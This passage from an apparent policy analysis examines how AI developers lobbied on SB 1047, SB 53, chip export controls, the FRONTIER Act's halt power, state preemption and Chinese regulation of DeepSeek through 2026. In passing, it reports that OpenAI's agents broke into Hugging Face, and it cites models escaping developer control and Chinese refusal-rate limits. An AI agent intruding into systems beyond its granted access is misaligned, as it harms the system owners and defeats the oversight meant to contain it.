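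OpenAI (2024) opposed California's AI safety bill, arguing that federal agencies should handle biological and nuclear risks and that a patchwork of state laws would drive engineers away. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). ThePrint reported that Google and Meta also sent him letters of concern.

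Anthropic first offered to support the bill if legislators amended it. After they made many of the changes, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs". It expected the bill to burden large laboratories, including Anthropic itself, and largely spare smaller companies. Like OpenAI, it thought the federal government might be best placed to handle national-security risks, but it doubted that Congress would act in time. As of December 2026, Congress had not passed an AI safety law.

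Anthropic objected to a provision that would have let the attorney general ask a court to enforce the bill before any harm occurred, saying this could lead to overreach. By 2026 Amodei was asking Congress to create a power to block models before they did harm. The change came roughly when Anthropic had said it might, since its 2024 letter predicted that stricter rules might make sense in "as little as 2-3 years", though a critic could see it as opportunism.

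Musk described the bill as "a tough call" but supported it, according to Fortune (2024). xAI was behind OpenAI, so his support and OpenAI's opposition fit the scenario in which rivals call for regulation and the leader opposes it. Meta's position does not fit, because Meta was also behind OpenAI but had misgivings about the bill. Meta released open models, which it could not recall, and this may have influenced its position more than trailing OpenAI did.

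Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, even though smaller, specialised ones might be equally dangerous. This was almost the opposite of the usual complaint about regulatory capture.

### Requests aimed at Chinese developers

A company can also ask the government to hold back its competitors without accepting any new limit itself. In March 2025, two months after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable reasoning model, OpenAI sent the White House its proposals for Trump's AI Action Plan. It called DeepSeek state-controlled and suggested that, at least in America and allied countries, Chinese-made models that created security risks should be banned. OpenAI later said it did not want to restrict people's use of DeepSeek, only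 to discourage other countries from relying on Chinese technology in their data centres. No general ban followed that year, although several agencies and states had already barred DeepSeek from government devices.

Anthropic's campaign for chip export controls has lasted longer. Amodei argued for tighter controls in a January 2025 essay prompted by DeepSeek's success. Anthropic also backed a Biden-era rule limiting chip exports to much of the world, but the Trump administration dropped that rule in May 2025. In January 2026, Amodei compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

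Anthropic stands to benefit from the controls, which slow its Chinese competitors, may leave more chips for American buyers and do little harm to its own business. But they also follow from its stated fear that an authoritarian government might build powerful AI first, so the request does not show which reason matters more to the company.

Nvidia, which makes the chips, had much more influence with the president. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had built a close relationship with Trump and lobbied for months before the administration let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in December 2025 (Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). By May, the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, though none had shipped.

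This is the best real example of one company's request for tighter rules failing because a president supported another company. It only partly matches *AI 2027*, because Nvidia supplies AI developers rather than competing with them to build the best model, and Anthropic was not trailing.

Trump kept supporting Huang after a scandal in November 2026 over Huang's affair with a suspected Chinese intelligence asset, and helped persuade Nvidia's board to reinstate him. Despite his support, Lau and colleagues report, the department issued a rule on 16 November to stop Chinese developers renting restricted chips through data centres abroad, and leaders of both parties in the House backed adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. Nvidia said it had stopped H200 shipments to China. Anthropic may get much of what it wanted, but more because of the scandal than because of its own campaign.

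### SB 53 and OpenAI's change of position

Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which required large developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers.

OpenAI (2025) asked Newsom in August to treat a developer as complying with state requirements if it had a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI or had signed the European Union's code of practice. OpenAI had already agreed to work with CAISI and signed the code, so the proposal would have let it meet the state's requirements through arrangements it had chosen. OpenAI also asked California to protect start-ups: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot."

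On 8 September Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill, which it said would turn practices that it and many other frontier developers already followed into legal duties. The bill therefore required little change from Anthropic and did little to hold back competitors with similar practices, though it would stop them from cutting back on safety disclosures to save time. By then legislators had removed a requirement for outside audits, a kind of rule that technology companies had opposed, according to Villpress' *Anthropic endorses California’s AI safety bill, SB 53*.

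Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025) reported that Anthropic was the only major AI company that had publicly supported it. An OpenAI spokesperson then called the law a path towards "harmonization with the federal government", according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

A year later, OpenAI asked California to make the law stricter. According to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the company wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to meet stronger cybersecurity standards. OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, before its agents broke into Hugging Face.

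Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the new duties could create a "moat" around established companies by raising costs for smaller ones, but that the protections might be necessary. The law applies to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, so it would not affect most start-ups unless California lowered the threshold. Large competitors with weaker safeguards are more likely to lose out, because a law would make them pay for new monitoring, while OpenAI had already paid for much of its own.

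OpenAI made this request ten days before the legislative session ended, which left legislators very little time to act on it. It endorsed two other bills only after the legislature had passed them:

- **SB 813** sets up a process for designating independent organisations that can assess AI models.
- **AB 1405** creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and transparency.

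In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) acknowledged that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of the bills on its new list, and attributed the change to the recent jump in AI's capabilities. Newsom signed both bills, according to CIO Dive. OpenAI could at most have influenced his decision to sign. Both laws mainly concern assessors, and neither creates a power to stop a developer's work.

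In the same post, published on 9 September 2026, Lehane called for mandatory national rules. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) had proposed a federal framework in June, centred on a stronger CAISI. Lehane now also wanted shared standards on when development should slow or stop. The rules would cover "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" with the most capable systems, including OpenAI, but not start-ups. He wanted Congress to act before it adjourned.

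A week after the request, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that Congress had essentially no chance of passing a law before the midterm elections. On 4 December, lawmakers still did not agree on what a law should contain, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

OpenAI also had commercial reasons to ask for regulation. The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) noted that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Seeming to take its recent failures seriously might reassure investors. But mandatory rules would expose OpenAI to penalties that a statement of concern would not.

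### Money for candidates on both sides

AI companies and their executives also spent heavily on the 2026 congressional elections. Their donations are useful evidence because, unlike public praise for regulation, they cost money.

Leading the Future, a political committee that favours lighter regulation, received $50 million from donors including Andreessen, his business partner Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman (Bloomberg Government, *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto’s Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected*, 2026). It promised to back candidates who supported a "national regulatory framework for AI", which NOTUS described as an industry euphemism for stopping states from enforcing their own AI laws.

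In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a nonprofit in the Public First network, which supports candidates who favour safety rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). WYSU (2026) reported that the nonprofit opposes federal attempts to freeze state laws without adequate federal safeguards. Citation Needed's *Public First* notes that critics suspect Anthropic of promoting policies that would benefit the company, and that the nonprofit does not have to name its donors.

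*The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an unsigned tracker of election filings, listed two Meta political committees with $65 million between them but described both as dormant. Meta's other committees had spent $1.9 million in state races.

The two main networks spent against each other in a June congressional primary in Manhattan, where Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, was a candidate. Public First spent $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Bores lost. OpenAI's employees objected so strongly to Leading the Future's role that Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million.

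| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stricter regulation | Lighter, national regulation |
| Prominent funder from an AI developer | Anthropic | Greg Brockman of OpenAI |
| Spending in the 2026 elections | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates for Congress elected | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48, with two races undecided |

Leading the Future's better success rate is weak evidence of influence, because many of its candidates were in safe seats. Some of them also disagreed with its donors. It spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida but supported state AI rules that the donors opposed. Public First helped to elect Wiener, the author of SB 1047 and SB 53, who will be able to work on federal legislation.

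Brockman gave $25 million in 2026 to a group that wanted lighter regulation, and in November he signed OpenAI's call for limits on superintelligence. The donation was his own, and the company may have had a different view. He may also have changed his mind after the summer's incidents. Still, a legislator who heard OpenAI ask for mandatory rules in September had reason to wonder how hard the company would work to get them.

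### Whether laggards ask and leaders resist

The main public record from 2023 to 2026 contains ten requests for rules or restrictions. Companies at or near the front made eight of them, and Musk made the other two when xAI was new or behind. The exact ratio means little, because three companies account for all ten requests and the numbers depend on how one groups the requests and judges each company's position. Still, the overall pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that companies ask for regulation mainly because they are losing.

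In the scenario, a lagging company asks for regulation and the leader resists, which has happened twice. Musk backed the 2023 pause and SB 1047, while OpenAI neither paused nor supported the bill. The reverse has also happened twice. IBM preferred a narrower approach when Altman asked for licensing, and Meta objected to SB 1047 while Anthropic gave it qualified support. SB 1047 fits both patterns, which suggests that a company's place in the race did not decide its position. Two leading companies disagreed on SB 53, which Anthropic supported and OpenAI lobbied against.

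OpenAI's record is the clearest evidence against the prediction. The company was among the leaders throughout, yet it asked for licensing in 2023, opposed a state bill in 2024, rejected the idea of government approval for releases in 2025 and wanted mandatory rules in 2026. Anthropic asked for more regulation as it moved from just behind OpenAI to the front.

Seven of the ten requests would have bound the company that made them. Two targeted only Chinese developers. The remaining one, the pause letter, was worded generally but would have stopped OpenAI while xAI caught up. None asked the government to halt a named American competitor. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI came closest. He accused the company of unlawful enrichment, asked a court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts and sought up to $134 billion, while OpenAI called the case a jealous attack on a competitor, according to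 Platformer. Because a court rather than a regulator had to decide the case, the president's view of OpenAI mattered much less.

Self-interest could explain most of the seven requests for rules that would bind the company asking, but it explains some better than others. Anthropic and OpenAI could gain if a law forced competitors to match safeguards they already had. They had less to gain from keeping out start-ups, because the rules they supported mostly exempted small companies. A company seeking to shut out competition, like the bootlegger in Yandle's theory, would not have wanted that exemption. Amodei's proposal for a federal power to block training and deployment is the hardest to explain by profit alone, because officials could use it against Anthropic, as they had used export controls against Fable 5. But Anthropic would expect to influence how Congress wrote the law.

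The outcomes give limited support to the scenario's claim about the president. No request for binding federal rules on developers led to a statute, but Altman's failed under Biden, who was much more open to regulation than Trump. A request can therefore fail without a president protecting anyone. Trump's refusal to slow the industry did hinder the requests made in autumn 2026, but it favoured no single developer.

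The industry's own requests could also fail despite the president's support. Although the administration favoured stopping state AI laws, the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on them from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The requests that became law all went through California, where the governor made the final decision.

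| Date | Who asked, and for what | Place in the race | Whom it would have slowed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Musk: a six-month pause above GPT-4's level | New entrant | Mainly OpenAI | No pause |
| May 2023 | OpenAI: licences for powerful models | Clear leader | Itself and companies catching up | No licensing law; voluntary commitments, then reporting duties |
| August 2024 | Anthropic: qualified support for SB 1047 | Close to the front | Large developers, including itself | Veto |
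| August 2024 | Musk: support for SB 1047 | Behind | Large developers, including xAI | Veto |
| From January 2025 | Anthropic: tighter chip export controls | Among the leaders | Chinese developers | H200 sales approved in December 2025; new restrictions in November 2026 |
| March 2025 | OpenAI: restrictions on DeepSeek and other Chinese models | Among the leaders | Chinese developers | No general ban that year |
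| September 2025 | Anthropic: support for SB 53 | Among the leaders | Large developers, slightly | Became law |
| August–September 2026 | OpenAI: a stricter SB 53; support for SB 813 and AB 1405 | Among the leaders | Large developers, including itself | SB 813 and AB 1405 became law |
| September 2026 | OpenAI: mandatory national rules | Among the leaders | Frontier developers, including itself | No federal law by early December |
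| September–November 2026 | Anthropic: regulation to pace development, then a power to halt it | Among the leaders | Frontier developers, including itself | Trump refused a slowdown; a voluntary accord; no federal law by early December |

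## Whether Congress and the states can act without the president

In *AI 2027*, only the executive can stop the leading developer. As of early December 2026, neither Congress nor any state had halted a frontier developer's work, so no real case had disproved this. But both have powers they can use without the president's consent, and Democratic victories in the November midterms gave many of those powers to his opponents.

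### Passing a law over a veto

When both chambers pass a bill, the president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it. If he does neither, the bill becomes law, unless Congress has adjourned in the meantime. Congress can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 representatives and 67 senators, so Democrats would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. They would need four Republican senators even to reach the 60 votes usually required to end a filibuster.

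Majorities of that size exist on some AI questions. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on federal permits and the electricity costs of data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). But that was a procedural vote, and the president had not vetoed the bill. Congress overrode only one of Trump's first-term vetoes, when it passed the annual defence bill over his objection in January 2021. He had vetoed it partly because it did not repeal a legal protection for online platforms. Republicans defied him over a bill that paid for the armed forces, so an AI measure would probably have its best chance inside a similar bill.

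### The TikTok law

Even a law with enough support to survive a veto needs someone to enforce it. In April 2024 Congress gave the Chinese company ByteDance until 19 January 2025 to sell TikTok's American business. After that, app stores and hosting companies that kept TikTok available would face fines of up to $5,000 per user. The House passed the package containing the law by 360 votes to 58 and the Senate by 79 to 18, well over two-thirds in each. The Supreme Court upheld the law unanimously on 17 January 2025.

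TikTok went offline in the United States on the night of 18 January and returned the next day, after Trump promised that the companies serving it would not be punished. On 20 January, his first day in office, he ordered the attorney general not to enforce the law for 75 days. The law allowed a single extension of up to 90 days, and only if the president certified that a sale was well advanced. Trump did not certify this, and by the end of September he had signed four more orders postponing enforcement. The attorney general also wrote to companies including Apple and Google, saying that the government was giving up its claims against them, which might protect them from a later president as well. In January 2026 a group of investors that included Oracle took control of a new American TikTok company, with ByteDance keeping just under 20%.

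Opponents of the delay had little chance of forcing Trump to act. Congress had given only the attorney general the power to seek fines, and courts are reluctant to tell the executive whom to prosecute. In 2023, the Supreme Court ruled that two states could not sue to make the federal government carry out more immigration arrests.

The law still had some effect while Trump refused to enforce it. Apple and Google kept TikTok out of their app stores until 13 February, presumably because they did not want to rely on a presidential order that contradicted a statute. TikTok had about 170 million American users, so the fines could in theory have reached $850 billion. ByteDance did give up majority ownership, though about a year late and on terms that Trump approved.

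Amodei wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. If a president suspended that rule for a year, a developer could finish the next model before anyone enforced the wait. A year's delay would therefore matter more for this rule than it does for a law about who owns an app.

### The president's power to dismiss regulators

Congress has often tried to protect enforcement from the president by giving it to an independent commission, whose members serve fixed terms. For example, the president could dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct in office. The Supreme Court upheld that restriction in 1935 in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, reasoning that the commission's work was mostly judicial and legislative.

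On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Court ruled six to three that the restriction was unconstitutional. The case concerned the two Democratic commissioners Trump had dismissed in March 2025. He had not accused them of neglect or misconduct. Their dismissal letters said only that their service was "inconsistent with the Administration's priorities", according to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026). Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that all that remained of the 1935 ruling was an exception for an agency that "exercises no part of the executive power". CBS News' *Supreme Court expands presidential firing power, overturning 90-year-old ruling* reported that the decision affects more than two dozen agencies and that the Court treated the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, separately.

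An agency that licensed models or ordered a company to stop a training run would clearly exercise executive power. The president could therefore dismiss its head for halting a company he favoured or refusing to halt one he disliked. Congress might try to give the agency's head the same protection from dismissal as the Federal Reserve's governors, but a court would probably question whether an AI regulator was similar enough to a central bank to justify it.

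Congress can get better protection from the wording of the law itself. It can write a waiting period or a capability limit into the statute, which leaves officials less to decide, and it can let people whom the president cannot dismiss sue over violations. State attorneys general are the obvious choice because most are elected and none answers to the White House.

### The halt power in the FRONTIER Act

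The main federal bill gives state attorneys general a role in some of its rules, but not in its power to halt AI development. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the House on 23 July. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft they had published in June. In a commentary on that draft, the research institute LawAI said the government was using powers never designed for frontier AI, with no due process for the company affected. LawAI called this a serious problem and wanted Congress to replace those powers quickly.

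The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A halt would proceed as follows:

1. The Commerce Secretary makes a preliminary determination that the development, release or internal use of a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", and issues a provisional order suspending or restricting it. The company first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
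2. The company can ask for a rapid hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most.
3. Before it lapses, the Secretary can replace it with a final order lasting up to 90 days, after setting out the facts and reasons in writing.
4. The Secretary can renew the final order for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding each time.

According to Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a company could challenge an order in the federal district court in Washington, and the penalty for breaking one would be up to $10 million per violation per day. The order would also cover modified versions of the model and, unless the order exempted them, later models trained largely on its outputs, so the company could not avoid the order by renaming or retraining the model.

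No existing American statute expressly gives an official power over all three points at which a government might intervene: training, internal deployment and release. The bill would let the government stop a particular dangerous model, but only if the Secretary foresees a material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also be helping someone to make a weapon of mass destruction or a cyber weapon, committing a serious crime with little human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. The government therefore could not use the bill to slow the industry on the grounds that research in general was moving too fast.

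The bill would also leave the decision with the executive. An outside auditor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary within 72 hours, but the bill says only that the Secretary "may" then issue an order. A president who wanted to protect the developer could tell the Secretary not to. The bill makes these orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, so no other department could do so. The same clause would give developers some protection against improvised orders like the one that took Fable 5 offline, although the Commerce Department might still describe such an order as an export matter.

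State attorneys general could help enforce the bill's rules on safety plans, audits and incident reports. They could seek fines of up to $1 million per violation per day and, if a very large developer broke the audit rules, a court order requiring it to comply. But a state's case under the audit rules would stop if the US attorney general sued over the same violations, and would resume only if a court dismissed the federal case without deciding it. A Justice Department that wanted to protect a company could therefore sue it first and settle cheaply.

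The bill made little progress in 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action after the bill was introduced and referred to committee on the same day. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven other bills based on the June draft passed the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. At that point, Obernolte was hoping for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote on a combined bill in December. Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January must be reintroduced.

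Trahan was already rewriting her bill to require developers to disclose any recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to build its own successors largely without people, and submit to audits of it. Lau and colleagues reported that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. The Democratic majority in the House could pass such a bill on its own, but losing Obernolte, the Republican co-author, would make it harder to find the votes to override a veto.

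### Chip controls in the defence bill

In early December, Congress was much closer to restricting the president's choices on chip exports. Lawmakers were adding three bills to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for the last half century:

- **The AI Overwatch Act** would block sales of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwells to China for at least 18 months, and aims to stop Chinese companies using such chips remotely.
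- **The Chip Security Act** would require location tracking or a similar safeguard for advanced chips sent abroad.
- **The Match Act** would restrict the chipmaking equipment that companies such as the Dutch firm ASML can sell to China.

On 3 December, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed from congressional leaders, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Anthropic and OpenAI support the three bills, The Business Times reported.

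The same method had failed a year earlier. The Gain AI Act, which would have given American buyers first claim on advanced AI chips, was dropped from the 2025 defence bill after Nvidia lobbied against it with the White House's support. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* says this happened after Jensen Huang met Trump. The president did not need to veto the measure, because his allies could get it removed while the two chambers negotiated a common text.

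In 2026, after Huang's own scandal had cost Nvidia much of its support in Congress, the three bills survived the same negotiations even though Trump was still friends with Huang. This is fairly good evidence that a president's support does not always protect a company from Congress, though it apparently took a spy scandal. It is weaker evidence that Congress could overrule Trump on AI, because he has repeatedly said China should not get Blackwell chips. The bills also restrict sales to China and would not slow an American developer.

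### Investigations by the new majority

A Democratic majority can also investigate AI developers without the president's signature, and from January its committee chairs can demand documents and testimony from them. Senator Ed Markey wrote on election night that someone would have to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas we'll be printing".

Congress could subpoena a developer's training schedule, incident reports and internal messages, which would show whether it had paused. If the company ignored the subpoena, the Justice Department, which answers to the president, would decide whether to prosecute. But the Senate can ask a federal court directly to enforce a subpoena against a private company, so a friendly administration could not block enforcement by declining to prosecute.

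No committee can order a company to stop training a model, but an investigation can push a company to change its behaviour. For example, before Huang testified in December, Nvidia announced that some overseas cloud providers would have to verify where its chips were. The effect on AI developers may depend on which committees take charge. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker of the House, had not ruled out a special committee on AI, but Lau and colleagues report that some incoming chairs lobbied against the idea to protect their own committees' authority.

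In an exit poll cited by Crowell & Moring, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, which gave lawmakers reason to be interested.

### The attempts to override state law

State legislatures can pass AI laws that the president opposes, as long as federal law does not displace them. This displacement is called preemption. An estimate by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast. The companies affected complain that they will have to follow dozens of different rules. Trump's administration and its allies in Congress have tried several times to stop this:

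| Date | Proposal | State laws it would displace | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | A ten-year ban in a budget bill | Most state regulation of AI | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| Late 2025 | An addition to the defence bill | State AI laws | Failed |
| March 2026 | The White House's legislative framework | Laws regulating AI development | Not enacted |
| June 2026 | The Great American AI Act draft | Laws on how companies build models, for three years | Its authors split it into separate bills |
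| July 2026 | The FRONTIER Act | New duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risks | In committee |
| November 2026 | Trahan's outline of a revised FRONTIER Act | Only laws less protective than the federal one | Full text not released |

Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) describes the June draft as Congress's third attempt, after the two in 2025. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* quotes the White House's argument for federal control, which is that AI development is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security. This argument has some force because a model trained in Texas can affect people in every state. But the Senate's 99 to 1 vote shows how unpopular it is to remove state laws without replacing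 them with a federal law.

Trump also tried to act without Congress. Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a $42.5 billion federal broadband programme. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so the task force has to persuade a judge that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute. The task force has no federal AI safety statute to cite. It could argue that a state law burdens interstate commerce, but the Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in 2023, when it rejected a challenge to California's ban on pork from pigs kept in very small pens.

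By June 2026 the administration's effort had stalled in the courts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Colorado's attorney general had threatened to sue over the order. Companies can also sue, as xAI did in December 2025 when it sued California over a law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. xAI argued that the law would expose trade secrets.

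Political pressure worked better in Utah. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, had written a bill requiring the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, and it passed a House committee without opposition. On 12 February the White House told the state Senate's majority leader in a letter that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). A president can therefore stop a state bill without a lawsuit if his party controls the legislature and its leaders listen to him. Four months later, Fiefia defeated a sitting Republican senator in a primary, and he plans to reintroduce the bill.

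That kind of pressure will work in fewer places after the midterms. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and won attorney general's offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. Republican officials do not always follow the White House. Transformer reported that Florida's Republican attorney general sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in 2026, claiming the company had knowingly caused harm in its pursuit of the AI race. If a state wins such a case, a judge can order the company to change its conduct, even if the president objects.

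### What the New York and Illinois laws can stop

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier developers. The laws mostly require companies to disclose information or have someone check it.

From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a safety framework and to report serious incidents within 72 hours. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have forbidden them to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban would have given the state power to stop a release, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed it.

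The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in $1 million about every ten minutes, so the fine alone would hardly deter it. Bad publicity and the risk of further lawsuits would probably deter it more.

Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits, which IAPP's *A view from DC* calls its main distinguishing feature. Transformer explained that the auditors check only whether a company follows its own safety framework, not whether the framework is good enough. For example, if Anthropic put its 14-day wait before internal use into its framework, an auditor could report that the company had used a new model on day five. But the auditor could not object if the framework never included the wait, or if Anthropic had removed it from a later version.

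These laws can hold a company to a pause it has promised but cannot impose one. They also give state officials information about incidents that federal officials might prefer to ignore. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop states from adding duties of this kind. Its preemption clause does not mention state laws that forbid the release of a dangerous model, but a developer could argue that such a law conflicts with the Commerce Secretary's power to decide.

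Even supporters of state regulation do not necessarily want states to take on that task. Fiefia said that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states deal with matters such as child safety and fraud (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He objected more to the June draft's three-year ban on new state laws, calling three years "a lifetime in AI."

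### Stopping the data centres

States and towns can slow frontier developers more directly, because they control much of the land, planning permission and electricity that new data centres need. In 2026 New York's legislature passed a one-year moratorium on data centres, Illinois suspended tax breaks for them, and voters around the country approved more than 40 ballot measures to restrict them.

Votes against data centres can limit an AI developer, even though most of the voters are worried about electricity bills, water or noise rather than superintelligence. A refusal does not stop a training run in an existing data centre, and a company can usually build in another state. Construction unions also want the work, and unions helped defeat restrictions in Illinois, Colorado, Maine and Pennsylvania. If enough places refuse, however, developers will have less computing power for future models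 than they planned, even if the president fully supports them.

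## How other governments treat their own and foreign developers

Foreign governments control what AI developers sell on their territory and, if a developer is based there, they also have power over its staff, offices and machines. They have no say over a data centre in Illinois, which the local town can refuse to host. Each government therefore has the most power over its own companies, which it also has the most reason to protect. China has faced that conflict with DeepSeek, and France with Mistral. Both companies are national champions, which means that their governments favour them because they expect the country to gain from their success. Italy, Britain and Australia have dealt mostly with foreign developers.

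### China's approval of public AI services

In August 2023 China introduced rules for companies that offer generative AI to the public. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice covers any general chatbot, the company must assess the service's security and file the results with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The filing works as an approval, because officials test the model and the company cannot launch it until they accept the filing. They had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024.

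A technical standard of February 2024 sets out the tests a model must pass. The company keeps a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, many of them political. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it ought to answer. The 5% limit prevents a company from passing with a model that refuses almost everything.

Amodei wants the US government to have a similar power to block a release, but the Chinese tests mostly cover what a chatbot says, not the dangers he has in mind. The Chinese rules also exempt companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the public, so DeepSeek can train a model and use it to build the next one without filing anything.

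Rules on human-like services, such as chatbots that act as a friend or partner, followed on 15 July 2026. The regulator's December 2025 draft would have required providers to remind users to take a break after two hours and to have a person take over when a user talked about suicide. As the date approached, the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable their custom human-like agents. Beijing was evidently willing to make two of its biggest technology companies give up a product, though this did not slow their research.

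### State direction of DeepSeek

China's leaders have supported DeepSeek since January 2025, when it released the reasoning model that made it famous. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, met Premier Li Qiang that month and attended a meeting with President Xi Jinping in February. But the government has also restricted the company.

In March 2025 Beijing reportedly advised AI executives not to visit the United States, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*. By May 2026, some founders, researchers and executives at private companies including DeepSeek and Alibaba needed approval for any trip abroad, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. In September the authorities extended the requirement to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, according to a Bloomberg report relayed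 by InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни* (2026). These reports rely on unnamed sources, and it is unclear how many people the travel restrictions cover.

The government has also influenced DeepSeek's choice of chips. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that officials had encouraged the company to train its next model on chips from the Chinese manufacturer Huawei instead of Nvidia's. The training runs kept failing, so DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training, used Huawei's to answer users' questions, and released the model later than planned. Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war* reported Trump's claim that Beijing was refusing to let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's H200 chips because "they want to develop their own".

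If these accounts are right, Beijing delayed DeepSeek, its best-known AI developer, to help its chip industry. Officials do not seem to have been worried that DeepSeek's models were dangerous. A government can therefore slow a leading developer it still supports if another national goal matters more.

Beijing has investigated DeepSeek too. In September 2026 Anthropic published a report accusing seven Chinese companies of misusing Claude. It alleged that DeepSeek and Moonshot, which makes the chatbot Kimi, had secretly passed their users' requests to Claude. Asianet Newsable's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Reportedly Face China Scrutiny Over Anthropic Claims* put Moonshot's share at more than 23 million exchanges between May and July. The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reported that China's internet regulator had opened an investigation.

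The regulator summoned all seven companies and then concentrated on DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. According to The Standard's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI face Beijing's probe over potential data leaks*, it sent officials to their offices to interview executives and staff because it feared that military, police and corporate information had reached the United States. Stan (2026) noted in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* that Alibaba was not the focus, although it had used Claude on a larger scale. Officials seem to have cared more about leaks of Chinese data than about companies copying an American model.

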